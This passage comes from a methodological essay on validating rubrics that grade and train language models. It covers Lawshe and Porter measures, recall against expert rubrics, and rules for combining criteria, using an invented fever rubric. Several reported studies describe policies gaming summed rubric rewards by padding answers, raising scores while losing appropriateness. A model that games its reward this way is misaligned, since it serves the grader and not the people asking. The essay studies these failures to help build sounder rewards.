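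Neither number shows what the fault is. The next table adds three variants: the four criteria kept after the vote, the same four without fluids, and a rubric that covers all five facets but weights triage at only 0.10 and home care at 0.40. Criteria in the first three rubrics have equal weights.

| Rubric | Mean of Lawshe's ratio | Porter's index | One minus divergence | Facets with no criterion |
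|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten criteria | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.68 | Relevance, clarity |
| Four criteria with positive ratios | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Relevance, clarity |
| Those four without fluids | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.76 | Relevance, clarity, home care |
| All five facets, badly weighted | No vote taken | 0.75 | 0.90 | None |

Deleting the fluids criterion improves the mean of Lawshe's ratio but worsens both measures of representativeness, so it is worth computing both kinds of measure. Two of the rubrics have a Porter index of 0.75, but one needs new criteria and the other needs only new weights. The last column is the one a developer can use to decide what to change.

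Reasonable people will also sort the criteria into categories differently. For example, "How often to take a temperature" could belong to triage, since a rising temperature affects how urgent the case is. Moving it there raises the original rubric's Porter index from 0.45 to 0.55. Two or more people should therefore sort the criteria independently and discuss the ones they place differently.

A more serious weakness is that both measures assume the blueprint is correct. If the paediatricians had also forgotten relevance and clarity, and had divided the weight of those two facets among the other three in the same proportions, the four-criterion rubric would have a Porter index of 0.92. Both measures also count a vague criterion as much as a precise one, and they do not distinguish criteria that reward inclusions from those that penalise faults.

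### Planting faults to test the audit

Researchers at Snorkel AI have applied several of these measures to rubrics for language models. An earlier version of their paper, *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), sorts rubric failures into eight modes. The current version, by Aich and colleagues, has a new title, uses the nine modes mentioned earlier, and adds an experiment with deliberately damaged rubrics.

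Aich and colleagues started with 60 expert-written rubrics for professional documents or programming tasks. They made 720 damaged copies, each with one kind of fault. For example, a language model made some criteria vague, needlessly rigid or easy to satisfy with surface features, and a program deleted criteria at random. They computed 17 signals for each copy, including the mean of Lawshe's ratio, a representativeness score equal to one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the share of the rubric devoted to core content, and a contamination score for content that doesn't belong.

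The simulated experts who rate these criteria change with the task. For a report on heart cases treated by ambulance crews, they include a medical director, a cardiologist and a records auditor. When Aich and colleagues replaced the scoring model with three models from other companies, the largest effects were about the same size. Those effects therefore aren't specific to one model, but this doesn't show that five real specialists would rate the criteria the same way.

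In the 480 copies where half the criteria were targets for damage, a simple statistical classifier using all 17 signals identified the planted fault in 75.0 per cent of cases. A strong language model asked directly identified it in 56.7 per cent, and guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The classifier had an advantage because it used the change between each damaged copy and its intact original, while the language model saw only the damaged copy. A developer with a new rubric has no intact original to compare it with.

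Deletion is the fault that matters most for construct underrepresentation. Copies with deletions lost 7.3 criteria on average, but the mean of Lawshe's ratio did not change significantly because the remaining criteria were as essential as before. Representativeness fell by only 0.38 standard deviations, the same amount as when the model made criteria rigid or easy to game. The shorter list was the clearest sign of deletion, but it is useful only to someone who knows how long the list should be. The contamination score did not change significantly for any fault.

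This experiment may understate how useful a representativeness score is. Random deletion removes about the same share of criteria from every facet, whereas a rubric writer who forgets relevance leaves out the whole facet. In the fever example, removing the last home-care criterion lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.76. A fairer test would delete one whole facet at a time.

Another signal, the rubrics' average relevance to the task, was easy to game. It rose when the model merged pairs of criteria into compound ones, because a compound criterion relates to more of the task. A developer who selected rubrics by average relevance would therefore gradually favour criteria that a grader cannot score cleanly.

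Weights need separate checks. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from core criteria to minor ones in 105 rubric copies without changing the wording, only one of the 17 signals responded. That signal was representativeness, whose formula uses weights. They therefore measured whether criteria with higher weights in the original expert rubrics had higher Lawshe ratios. The average correlation was weakly positive, at 0.195, but it was negative in the 10 of 48 rubrics mentioned earlier. The other 12 rubrics could not be compared this way because the simulated panel gave every criterion the same ratio.

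The label "weighted backwards" is accurate for those ten rubrics but a little strong. A correlation just below zero is enough to count, and across all 60 rubrics about 84 per cent of the weight lay on criteria that the panel judged essential. It is more worrying that an answer could fail a core requirement and still keep, on average, 95 per cent of the score. This can happen even when the weights are in the right order, if the rubric has many criteria.

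### Recall against expert rubrics

Where experts have already written a rubric for the same task, an auditor can skip the categories and match the expert criteria directly to those in the rubric under test. Recall is the share of expert criteria that have a counterpart in that rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers with known human preferences, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers.

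Five automatic methods recovered between 26.3 and 53.8 per cent of the human criteria. CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria that people selected, recovered the most. Longer lists helped only modestly. A method that generated 4.4 criteria per prompt recovered 35.4 per cent, and one that generated 13.2 recovered 40.4 per cent.

One prompt reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires an answer to notice this and ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3 per cent and calculates a total. More arithmetic criteria would not have helped, because the missing facet was honesty about what the question leaves out.

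Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also measured how such rubrics affect a judge's accuracy. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the preferred answer in 57.8 per cent of pairs with its own rubrics and in 84.9 per cent with the human ones. Across seven models, the human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points. Omissions explain some of this gap. When Gemini-3-Flash used random subsets of the human criteria, its accuracy rose from 75.4 per cent with two criteria to 85.3 per cent with eight. But its own complete rubrics gave only 58.0 per cent, well below the result with two human criteria. The generated rubrics also contained much that the annotators had not asked for, which could outweigh the criteria that mattered. Since the benchmark consists of hard cases, the gap may well be smaller on ordinary prompts.

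One seemingly obvious remedy is to generate more criteria and then choose among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tried this on legal reviews for mergers and acquisitions, where each task comes with a set of contracts, schedules and memos. To find criteria, their system proposes them freely, goes through the contracts provision by provision, follows each named entity across documents, and checks stated facts against the schedules. A last step restores details such as dates and amounts.

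On four held-out tasks, the system produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, while the expert rubrics had 58 to 73. On average, the candidates matched 87.6% of the expert criteria, but the 60 highest-ranked candidates matched only 34.9%. To test whether 60 was too few, Karkehabadi and colleagues had a second procedure choose 60 candidates using the expert rubric, and these also matched 87.6%. The 60 highest-ranked candidates therefore matched so few expert criteria because the ranking had placed the necessary candidates too low.

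Much of this is due to the ranking method, which scores each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours. If a requirement appears in six wordings, all six rank near the top. Like Lawshe's ratio, the method rates criteria one at a time and ignores what the rest of the set already covers. Rubrics written in a single call to the same model recovered 0.782 on average across the three task families. Unless those rubrics were very long, the 0.349 is due more to this ranking method than to the general difficulty of selecting criteria. However, two attempts to prune the pool with a language model did worse than the similarity ranking on a measure that combines precision and recall.

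In the experiment, each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10 points of recall, whereas generating more criteria along the existing lines added at most 1.5. This suggests that for the fever rubric, going through the danger signs and then the ways an answer could confuse a parent would find more of the missing criteria than asking a model for fifty more. These results come from only four tasks in one field. The same model wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched, and no person checked its matches.

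Measured coverage can depend heavily on which model matches the generated criteria to the expert ones. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, compared generated rubrics with expert criteria from HealthBench and RubricBench, using two models to decide the matches. For the same generated rubrics, coverage was 57.4 per cent with one model and 43.9 per cent with the other. Organising the criteria as a tree instead of a flat list, the improvement they were testing, raised coverage by 5.2 points with one model and 1.8 with the other. Coverage figures from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the papers used the same matching procedure.

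### Whether expert rubrics are a sound yardstick

Measuring recall against the expert rubric assumes that the rubric covers the whole construct, which the evidence contradicts. The RubricBench rubrics are short by design. A senior reviewer merged two annotators' drafts and kept only the criteria that had consensus, and the guidelines asked for essential conditions, not an exhaustive list. A generated criterion with no match may be useless, or it may be a sound one that the annotators left out. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call all such criteria "hallucinations" and report rates of 54 to 76 per cent, but that label is too harsh. Qian and colleagues counted valid criteria that the expert rubrics lacked and reported rates of 11.5 per cent with one model and 27.5 per cent with the other.

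People who examined expert rubrics directly also found gaps. In the earlier Snorkel AI study, three annotators looked for eight kinds of failure and marked 47.4 per cent of the human-written rubrics, and 36.7 per cent of the model-written ones, as lacking a criterion for something the prompt required. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to style, saying that people tend to write specific criteria and overlook some requirements, while models cover more requirements less precisely.

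Experts can also differ for legitimate reasons. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, point out that financial institutions have their own compliance rules and their own definitions of what counts as material, so one firm's rubric may be the wrong standard for another. They also tested generated rubrics on three finance benchmarks. These rubrics matched more of the experts' criteria, including expected values, than any rival method did. But the resulting scores tracked expert scoring only as closely as the strongest rival's did, so some of the additional matches evidently made little difference to the scores.

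Expert rubrics are still worth comparing against, because the RubricBench results link them to an outside measure, people's preferences between answers. A sensible auditor would treat each unmatched expert criterion as a probable gap but would not count unmatched generated criteria as errors. The auditor also needs to know how well experts match each other. If two paediatricians working separately recover only 60 per cent of each other's criteria, a model that recovers 54 per cent does nearly as well as a second paediatrician. Any project that has two people draft each rubric, as RubricBench did, can calculate the match between experts before merging the drafts.

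### Whether detected gaps are real

Most prompts have no expert rubric to compare with, so some projects ask a language model to find a rubric's omissions by checking it against the prompt alone. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model split the prompt into requirements and mark each one as covered, partly covered or uncovered. The model then writes criteria for the gaps, with instructions to avoid any that fit only one way of solving the task. This guards against a common false alarm, in which the model takes one good answer as the standard and reports every part of it that the rubric doesn't mention. The check works best when the prompt states its requirements explicitly. A frightened parent does not ask for relevance or clarity, so the check could miss that a rubric omits them.

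Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used the RIFT definitions to examine HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. GPT-5.4 flagged a missing criterion in 97.7 per cent of the conversations. At least three of five detectors flagged one in 89.1 per cent.

These rates are less surprising given that the benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation (1,135 in total) and that one uncovered requirement makes a rubric count as incomplete. Hardly any pair of criteria could cover everything a good clinical answer needs. The reports may therefore be mostly correct but of little use, because a warning that applies to nearly every rubric doesn't help a developer decide which ones to repair.

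The detectors also agreed poorly, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the kind of failure. The same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 when they judged whether answers met the criteria. For missing criteria, a low kappa means that the detectors cannot consistently identify the few complete rubrics, but it does not show that the incomplete ones are adequate. If two detectors flag 98 and 90 per cent of rubrics at random, they agree on 88 per cent of them and their kappa is still zero.

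MentalHealthBench has about four criteria per conversation. In a sample of 200 conversations, one detector reported missing criteria in 65.5 per cent and another in 60.0 per cent, with a kappa of 0.41. Both flagged 49.0 per cent, neither flagged 23.5 per cent, and they disagreed on the remaining 27.5 per cent. The lower rates fit the idea that longer rubrics leave fewer gaps, but they don't prove it because the detectors were different models from GPT-5.4.

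Dixit and Hosseini had no human labels to show how many of the reports were correct. The closest evidence comes from the earlier Snorkel AI study, whose three annotators agreed well on missing criteria (a kappa of 0.69), so people can evidently apply the definition consistently. When Qi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with expert labels on 50 rubrics, the model reached an F1 score of 0.69 for missing criteria. F1 combines the share of true gaps that a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. If omissions were about as common in those 50 rubrics as in the ones described above, a detector that flagged every rubric would have scored between 0.54 and 0.64, only a little below GPT-5.2.

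On this evidence, most of the flagged clinical rubrics probably omit something, but an unknown share of the omissions would make no practical difference. Dixit and Hosseini regraded answers after splitting up bundled criteria but not after adding missing ones, so their results do not show whether the additions would change any scores. The 97.7 per cent figure does not measure the share of rubrics that would mislead a policy in training.

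To test a detector before relying on it, a developer can take a rubric that the paediatricians agree is complete and make a copy without any of the criteria for one facet. The developer then runs the detector on both versions and records whether it identifies the deleted facet and how often it reports gaps in the complete version. A detector that reports gaps in both versions fails the test, even if its explanations sound plausible.

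People should also check a sample of the detector's reports. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, had two human auditors review each of 180 sampled tasks and judge whether the rubric covered the key conditions for success. It concluded that the rubrics were reasonable, with the remaining problems concentrated in a few borderline cases. But the auditors could see the full rubric, and someone who has just read six sensible criteria about home care may not think of relevance. It is safer to have experts list the essential requirements from the prompt alone, then show them the rubric and the detector's reports.

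For each omission the experts confirm, the developer can write a trial criterion and apply it to existing answers. If only some pass, the omission is already affecting their ranking. If they all pass, the omission doesn't affect how those answers compare, but it may still do harm in training.

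## Deciding how separate criteria combine into one score

A rubric can have a criterion for every facet and still favour the wrong answer, because the rule for combining verdicts into one score determines which faults an answer can make up for. Gunjal and colleagues' sodium bicarbonate rubric checks the dose, yet an answer that recommends twice the safe amount can score 0.81 if it meets every other criterion.

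Under the structural aspect of validity, Messick asks for structural fidelity, which means that a score should combine the parts of a performance in the way those parts combine in the construct. If a warm manner can make up for a slightly disorganised explanation, the rule should add the marks for the two. But a rule that lets warmth make up for failing to diagnose meningitis misrepresents good medicine if warmth can't do so in practice, however accurately the examiner marks each part.

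Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick pointed out that Kane did not examine the use of a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills offset weakness in others. A student who is very good at factoring but can't handle fractions could get the same total as one who is adequate at both. Messick suggested setting a minimum standard for each prerequisite skill instead, but left open whether this would place students better.

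### Sums, hurdles and gates

Compensatory scoring adds up the parts and looks only at the total. Conjunctive scoring requires a pass on every part. Gated scoring lies between them: a few essential items must all be right, and the rest add up as usual. With verdicts $g_k$ of 0 or 1, weights $w_k$ that total 1, and a set $E$ of essential criteria, the three rules are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k g_k \qquad R_{\text{all}} = \prod_k g_k \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = \Big(\prod_{k \in E} g_k\Big) \sum_k w_k g_k$$

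To pass the clinical examination run by MRCP(UK), which administers postgraduate examinations for physicians, candidates need a minimum mark in each of seven skills and a total of at least 126 out of 168. The seven minimums add up to only 114, so a candidate who gets exactly the minimum in every skill still fails. Candidates need 28 out of 32 marks for maintaining patient welfare but only 20 out of 32 for clinical judgement, so high marks in other skills can offset far fewer marks lost for endangering a patient.

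Other examinations can fail a candidate over a single step. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian course on hormonal IUDs with a 62-item checklist. To pass the station, trainees had to get all of the critical steps and 80 per cent of the ordinary ones right. The skill sheet in *Paramedic Portfolio*, from the US registry of emergency medical technicians (NREMT), lists critical failures that include not obtaining information vital to the diagnosis and scoring below 86 out of 112.

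Some evidence suggests that gates match how experts judge. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, studied a test in which physiotherapy students help a patient move in bed. Nine teachers reviewed its 48 items and unanimously named 14 as essential to safety. Other teachers watched 85 students and gave each an overall pass or fail. In a model that included both scores, each extra point on the safety items multiplied the odds of a pass by about 19, while the total score had no clear effect. Only 12 students failed, so the true multiplier could be anywhere from 2 to 157. The result supports treating safety separately, though a sum with very large safety weights might fit the teachers' judgments as well as a gate.

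*Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that conjunctive scoring, which gates impose, tends to be less reliable than compensatory scoring, although educators often insist on a pass in every exam paper. Adding up marks averages out marking errors, whereas a single error can fail a good candidate under a conjunctive rule. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. An answer that meets all six criteria in an all-or-nothing group will lose the group's credit about a quarter of the time.

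In examinations, the rule for combining scores often changes few results. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 9 of 13 surgical trainees passed whether they needed only the overall mark or also had to pass half the stations. When Tappan and colleagues applied a separate safety standard to 92 earlier students, 89 passed, compared with 91 under an ordinary pass mark for the total. The rules give different results for people with uneven skills, and these groups had few such people. But training a policy on a summed score can make its skills uneven, because the policy can raise its reward by improving whatever is easiest.

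### The fever answers under four rules

The invented fever rubric has ten equally weighted criteria: two on triage, one on accuracy, six on home care and one on including a disclaimer. Answer A, which is sound, meets both triage criteria, the accuracy criterion and two of the home care criteria. Answer B meets all six home care criteria and the disclaimer criterion. The last column shows the version of Answer A that hides its advice among muddled words about thermometers.

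| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer A, buried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten criteria | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gate on the two triage criteria | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two groups: triage with accuracy, home care with the disclaimer | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| One group of all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate ranks the two answers correctly. Using two groups increases B's mistaken lead from 0.20 to 0.40. Answer A completes the triage group, worth 0.30, but loses its credit for fluids and clothing because it omits the other home-care items. Answer B completes the home-care group, worth 0.70. A group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, so grouping does not correct a rubric that gives the most weight to the wrong criteria. Putting all the criteria in a single group is the strictest rule, and it gives both answers the same score, so GRPO gets no signal to favor one over the other.

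The gate works because somebody decided that triage was essential. The paediatricians' one-page statement gives each facet a weight but no rule for combining them. If the facet scores are added, an answer that is perfect except for its triage decision scores 0.65. If the paediatricians find that absurd, they are already treating triage as a gate and should say so in the statement. They also need to decide how much failing the gate lowers the score, since a zero for every failure would rate an answer that recommends a slightly late referral the same as one that is dangerously wrong.

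### A policy trained on a weighted sum

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained medical policies from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, under several of these rules. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt and rubrics of about 20 to 30 criteria. One language model graded the answers during training, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the finished policies.

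The researchers scored each policy on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that papers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which were never used in training. These criteria concern whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts on such criteria nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

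After training on a weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three training runs. Its answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. For the test prompt "My baby has a fever," the policy trained on a sum wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which was to avoid a wordy referral that could distract the parent from seeking care.

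The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical decision, such as ruling out an emergency or choosing tests. A language model does the sorting once, before training, and rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups. The group on recognising an emergency holds 59 of the 233 points and fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The grader returns one verdict per group, and the groups' weights add up as before.

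### Finding the incentives before training

A developer can see some of what a reward encourages without training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. In the table, "verbatim groups" are ProRubric's groups with the criteria in their original wording. With "one overall score", the grader reads the whole list of criteria and gives one rating from 1 to 10, much like the variant that did best for Gunjal and colleagues.

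| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Verbatim groups | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

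A harmless paraphrase changes every reward by about a point, so smaller changes mean little. The sum rises substantially when an answer adds a name and barely falls when it removes the one recommendation that matters, so an answer that does both gains points overall. ProRubric heavily penalizes the needless test but deducts only 2.2 points for the deleted recommendation, which is surprisingly little for a method meant to protect the key decision.

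The mathematics of grouping suggests why. Suppose an answer meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the other criteria. Under a sum, the expected reward rises at a fixed rate as $p_i$ rises, equal to the criterion's share of the total weight. If the criterion belongs to an all-or-nothing group $I_k$ with share $W_k$ of the weight, the rate is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = W_k \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

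so improving a criterion pays only as far as the answer already meets the rest of its group. Take a group made of the fever rubric's two triage criteria and its fever threshold, with a weight of 0.30. A policy gives the danger signs and the threshold 90 per cent of the time but tells the parent to see a doctor today only 20 per cent of the time. Under a sum, all three criteria pay at a rate of 0.10. Under grouping, the advice to see a doctor pays 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.243, while the danger signs pay 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.054. The policy now has most to gain from the decision it keeps missing.

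If the policy meets each of the three criteria only 20 per cent of the time, every rate falls to 0.012, about an eighth of the rate under the sum. Grouping therefore gives a weak policy little to learn from. For the same reason, deleting the key recommendation from an answer that already fails a group doesn't lower its score further, which probably explains the small penalties in the table.

### Changing the rule and leaving the criteria alone

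The researchers then trained policies under each reward, along with several controls. All figures below are averages of three runs with the 4B model.

| Policy | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Verbatim groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
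| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Verbatim grouping, which kept the wording of the criteria unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost by summing. All three of its runs finished with higher scores than any of the three runs that used the sum. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points. A version that gave each group partial credit reached 36.3, so all-or-nothing verdicts were not necessary. Training with a single group did as well on appropriateness but produced less coverage, and in about two thirds of its GRPO comparisons every answer got the same reward.

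Reweighting the criteria changed nothing, even with the weight removed from formatting and duplicate criteria. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely helped. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test does not fully rule out length as a cause. But length alone cannot explain the loss of appropriateness, because the policy trained on one overall score wrote 10,700 characters on average and was judged far more appropriate. A strong penalty for drifting away from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3 but removed most of the gain in coverage.

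Training with ProRubric still leaves the policy 17 points below the untrained model at 4B, and by a similar margin at 8B. ProRubric adds its group scores together, so a policy can still earn more by writing more, and the trained policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, which uses no reward, did better in medicine. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, though it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test. The claim that ProRubric is the better method rests on its average over seven benchmarks in four fields, which was the highest at both model sizes.

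### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model, and they blame what rubrics leave out. In their rubrics, 90.2 per cent of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 per cent to criteria that reward it for avoiding a fault. They argue that it is easy to list facts an answer should include, but much harder to list every way it could become bloated, misleading or overconfident. They call their evidence correlational and suggest three experiments to test this explanation: reweighting the criteria, adding negative ones and updating the rubrics during training.

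The ProRubric paper argues that the criteria did not cause the damage, since changing only the aggregation reduced it. But it also reports experiments close to the first two of these. Reweighting failed, while adding one fixed criterion to every rubric, which asked the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised the weighted sum's result from 26.0 to 34.2. That gain of 8.2 points is almost as large as the 8.9 from verbatim grouping. The same criterion raised the ProRubric method's result from 36.8 to 43.1.

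The added criterion had two advantages: it asks for nearly the same thing the physician criteria check, and the researchers gave it the weight of an average group, between a sixth and a third of the total. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on something close to the test. Even so, adding one criterion helped so much that missing criteria probably played some part.

Some of the changes to the aggregation also changed what was being graded. No criterion forbade a needless high-risk test, so ProRubric's penalty for it must come from the failure clauses or the rewriting, which add content to the rubric. Removing the clauses led to a 2.3-point drop, but the removal was incomplete because it caught only certain phrasings. A grader that gives one overall score also penalizes the needless test, presumably because it applies medical standards that aren't in the rubric. Verbatim grouping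 is the cleanest comparison, but the grader still gave one verdict on each group. A stricter experiment would collect separate verdicts and multiply them.

The evidence that summing is to blame is weaker in science. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, using one overall score, and rewording the criteria one at a time each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The researchers accept that wording also matters in science.

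Both explanations hold in medicine, and they reinforce each other. A sum rewards every addition, and a rubric without a criterion for relevance doesn't penalize padding. Changing the rule reduces the reward for additions but cannot penalize padding without a relevance criterion, since Answer A and its buried version get the same score in every row of the fever table. A developer who has confirmed that a facet is missing should add a criterion for it before experimenting with groups, but should not expect that criterion to stop a policy from giving up the key decision to earn easier points.

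### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria should count only if another one is met. An answer shouldn't earn points for using evidence if the evidence is false, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical caveat if it gave no medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the error of counting such criteria anyway "false credit propagation". It can occur even when every verdict is right, because a sum includes each verdict whether or not its condition is met.

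Their method, GEAR, links the criteria of each rubric in a graph. A prerequisite link reduces a criterion's credit when its parent fails, and an activation link cancels it. If $p_i$ is the grader's score for criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives when parent $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. Suppose the six home-care criteria in the fever rubric have "see a doctor today" as a strong prerequisite. Answer B keeps a fifth of its home-care credit, or 0.12, plus 0.10 for the disclaimer, and scores 0.22. Answer A stays at 0.50. This has the effect of a gate but leaves some difference between a poor answer and a worse one.

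Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench conversations after training with GEAR, compared with 56.7 after training with a plain sum. Randomly rewiring the links lowered the score to 55.8, so the gain depends on having sensible links. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the GEAR policy in 73 per cent of the untied pairs. Writing the same conditions into the criteria and then summing recovered about half of the average gain across three benchmarks.

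Hard gates on the same graph did worse than the sum, at 54.6. On human-labelled cases, hard gating kept only 23 per cent of the credit that answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65 per cent. This seems to conflict with the success of verbatim groups in the ProRubric experiments, and grader error is a likely reason. HealthBench rubrics had about eleven links each, and with hard gates one wrong verdict on a parent removes the credit for everything that depends on it. This is a reason to use hard gates only for the few criteria where a failure should cancel the rest, and to check the grader carefully on those.

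Lv and colleagues state that GEAR cannot recover a criterion that the rubric omits. It can also miss links. Two reviewers found 91.7 per cent of 180 sampled links valid, but nobody counted the links missing from the graph.

### Rules that change the weights

Graders that return fractions instead of yes or no can unintentionally change how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a grader can correctly score met criteria above unmet ones but leave a wider gap for some criteria than for others. If it gives 0.9 when the fluids criterion is met and 0.1 when it is unmet, but 0.6 and 0.4 for urgency, fluids count four times as much as urgency in a sum with equal weights. Rounding each verdict to 0 or 1 removes the imbalance but produces many ties.

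Item response theory, which is used in testing, offers another alternative to adding points. It treats each answer as evidence about an underlying ability and gives more weight to items that separate strong candidates from weak ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-parameter version to rubric verdicts. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO.

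The method assumes that all the criteria indicate one shared quality, which is a strong assumption for a rubric with gaps. In the fever rubric, six of the ten criteria concern home care, so the inferred quality could be mostly thoroughness about home care. A triage criterion whose scores don't rise and fall with the others would then look like a weak item and lose influence, although structural fidelity would call for giving it more.

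### Splitting bundled criteria

The wording of a single criterion can also contain a combination rule. "At least one of the following" gives full credit for any item on a list, while "all of the following" gives no credit unless the answer covers every item. To measure how much these phrases matter, Dixit and Hosseini split the points for each bundled criterion in HealthBench Professional equally among its items and had the same grader mark the same answers again.

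Splitting a bundled criterion into separate criteria should lower scores for "at least one" bundles, because an answer that mentions one item of three now gets a third of the points instead of all of them. It should raise scores for "all" bundles, because partial credit becomes possible. As predicted, in the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8.4 points with one grader and 15.9 with another, and splitting "all" bundles raised them by 18.9. A change in the grader's overall strictness would have moved both scores in the same direction.

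Splitting has the opposite effect for penalties, because an answer that commits one listed fault no longer receives the full deduction. Penalties make up 53 per cent of the "at least one" bundles in MentalHealthBench but only 11 per cent in HealthBench Professional. Splitting all the bundles therefore raised most models' scores on MentalHealthBench and lowered them on HealthBench Professional.

The models' ranking stayed the same on both benchmarks. This is more reassuring for people comparing finished models than for people training one, because a change of several points can reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt.

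Splitting bundled requirements into separate items with their own points, as Dixit and Hosseini recommend, goes too far as a general rule. They acknowledge that the physician may have meant "at least one of" or "all of". If the fever panel wants an answer to both urge a visit today and name the danger signs, splitting that criterion lets an answer earn points for doing only one. But bundles are hard to grade, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often credit a compound criterion when an answer meets only part of it. A developer can avoid both problems by having the grader judge each item separately and a program apply the "all" or "at least one" rule to the verdicts.

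## Testing whether better performers score higher

After choosing the criteria and the rule for combining them, a developer can test the score on work whose quality is already known. If the score measures expertise, experts should outscore novices. Testers call the result of this comparison known-groups evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, illustrate this kind of test with a questionnaire about attitudes to the church. Its makers showed that church members and non-attenders scored differently. Attendance is only a rough sign of attitude, so Cronbach and Meehl expected the groups' scores to overlap. But if the groups had scored the same, there would have been serious doubt about whether the questionnaire measured attitude.

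Finding no difference in scores between better and worse performers is more informative than finding the expected one, because a difference can have several explanations. *Much ado about differences* (Cook, 2015) gives the example of a test on which senior doctors outscore trainees. The test might measure skill in cardiology, skill in lung medicine or the amount of grey hair, and the scores alone can't show which. Similarly, when a large model outscores a small one on a rubric, its answers may be more accurate, but they may also be longer and tidier.

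Comparing widely separated groups also makes a test look better than it is. Cook cites research on diagnostic tests, where studies that compared known patients with healthy people overestimated accuracy threefold. Teachers mostly use tests on people at the same stage of training, who are harder to tell apart. GRPO is an extreme case because it compares answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt.

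### When experienced doctors scored worst

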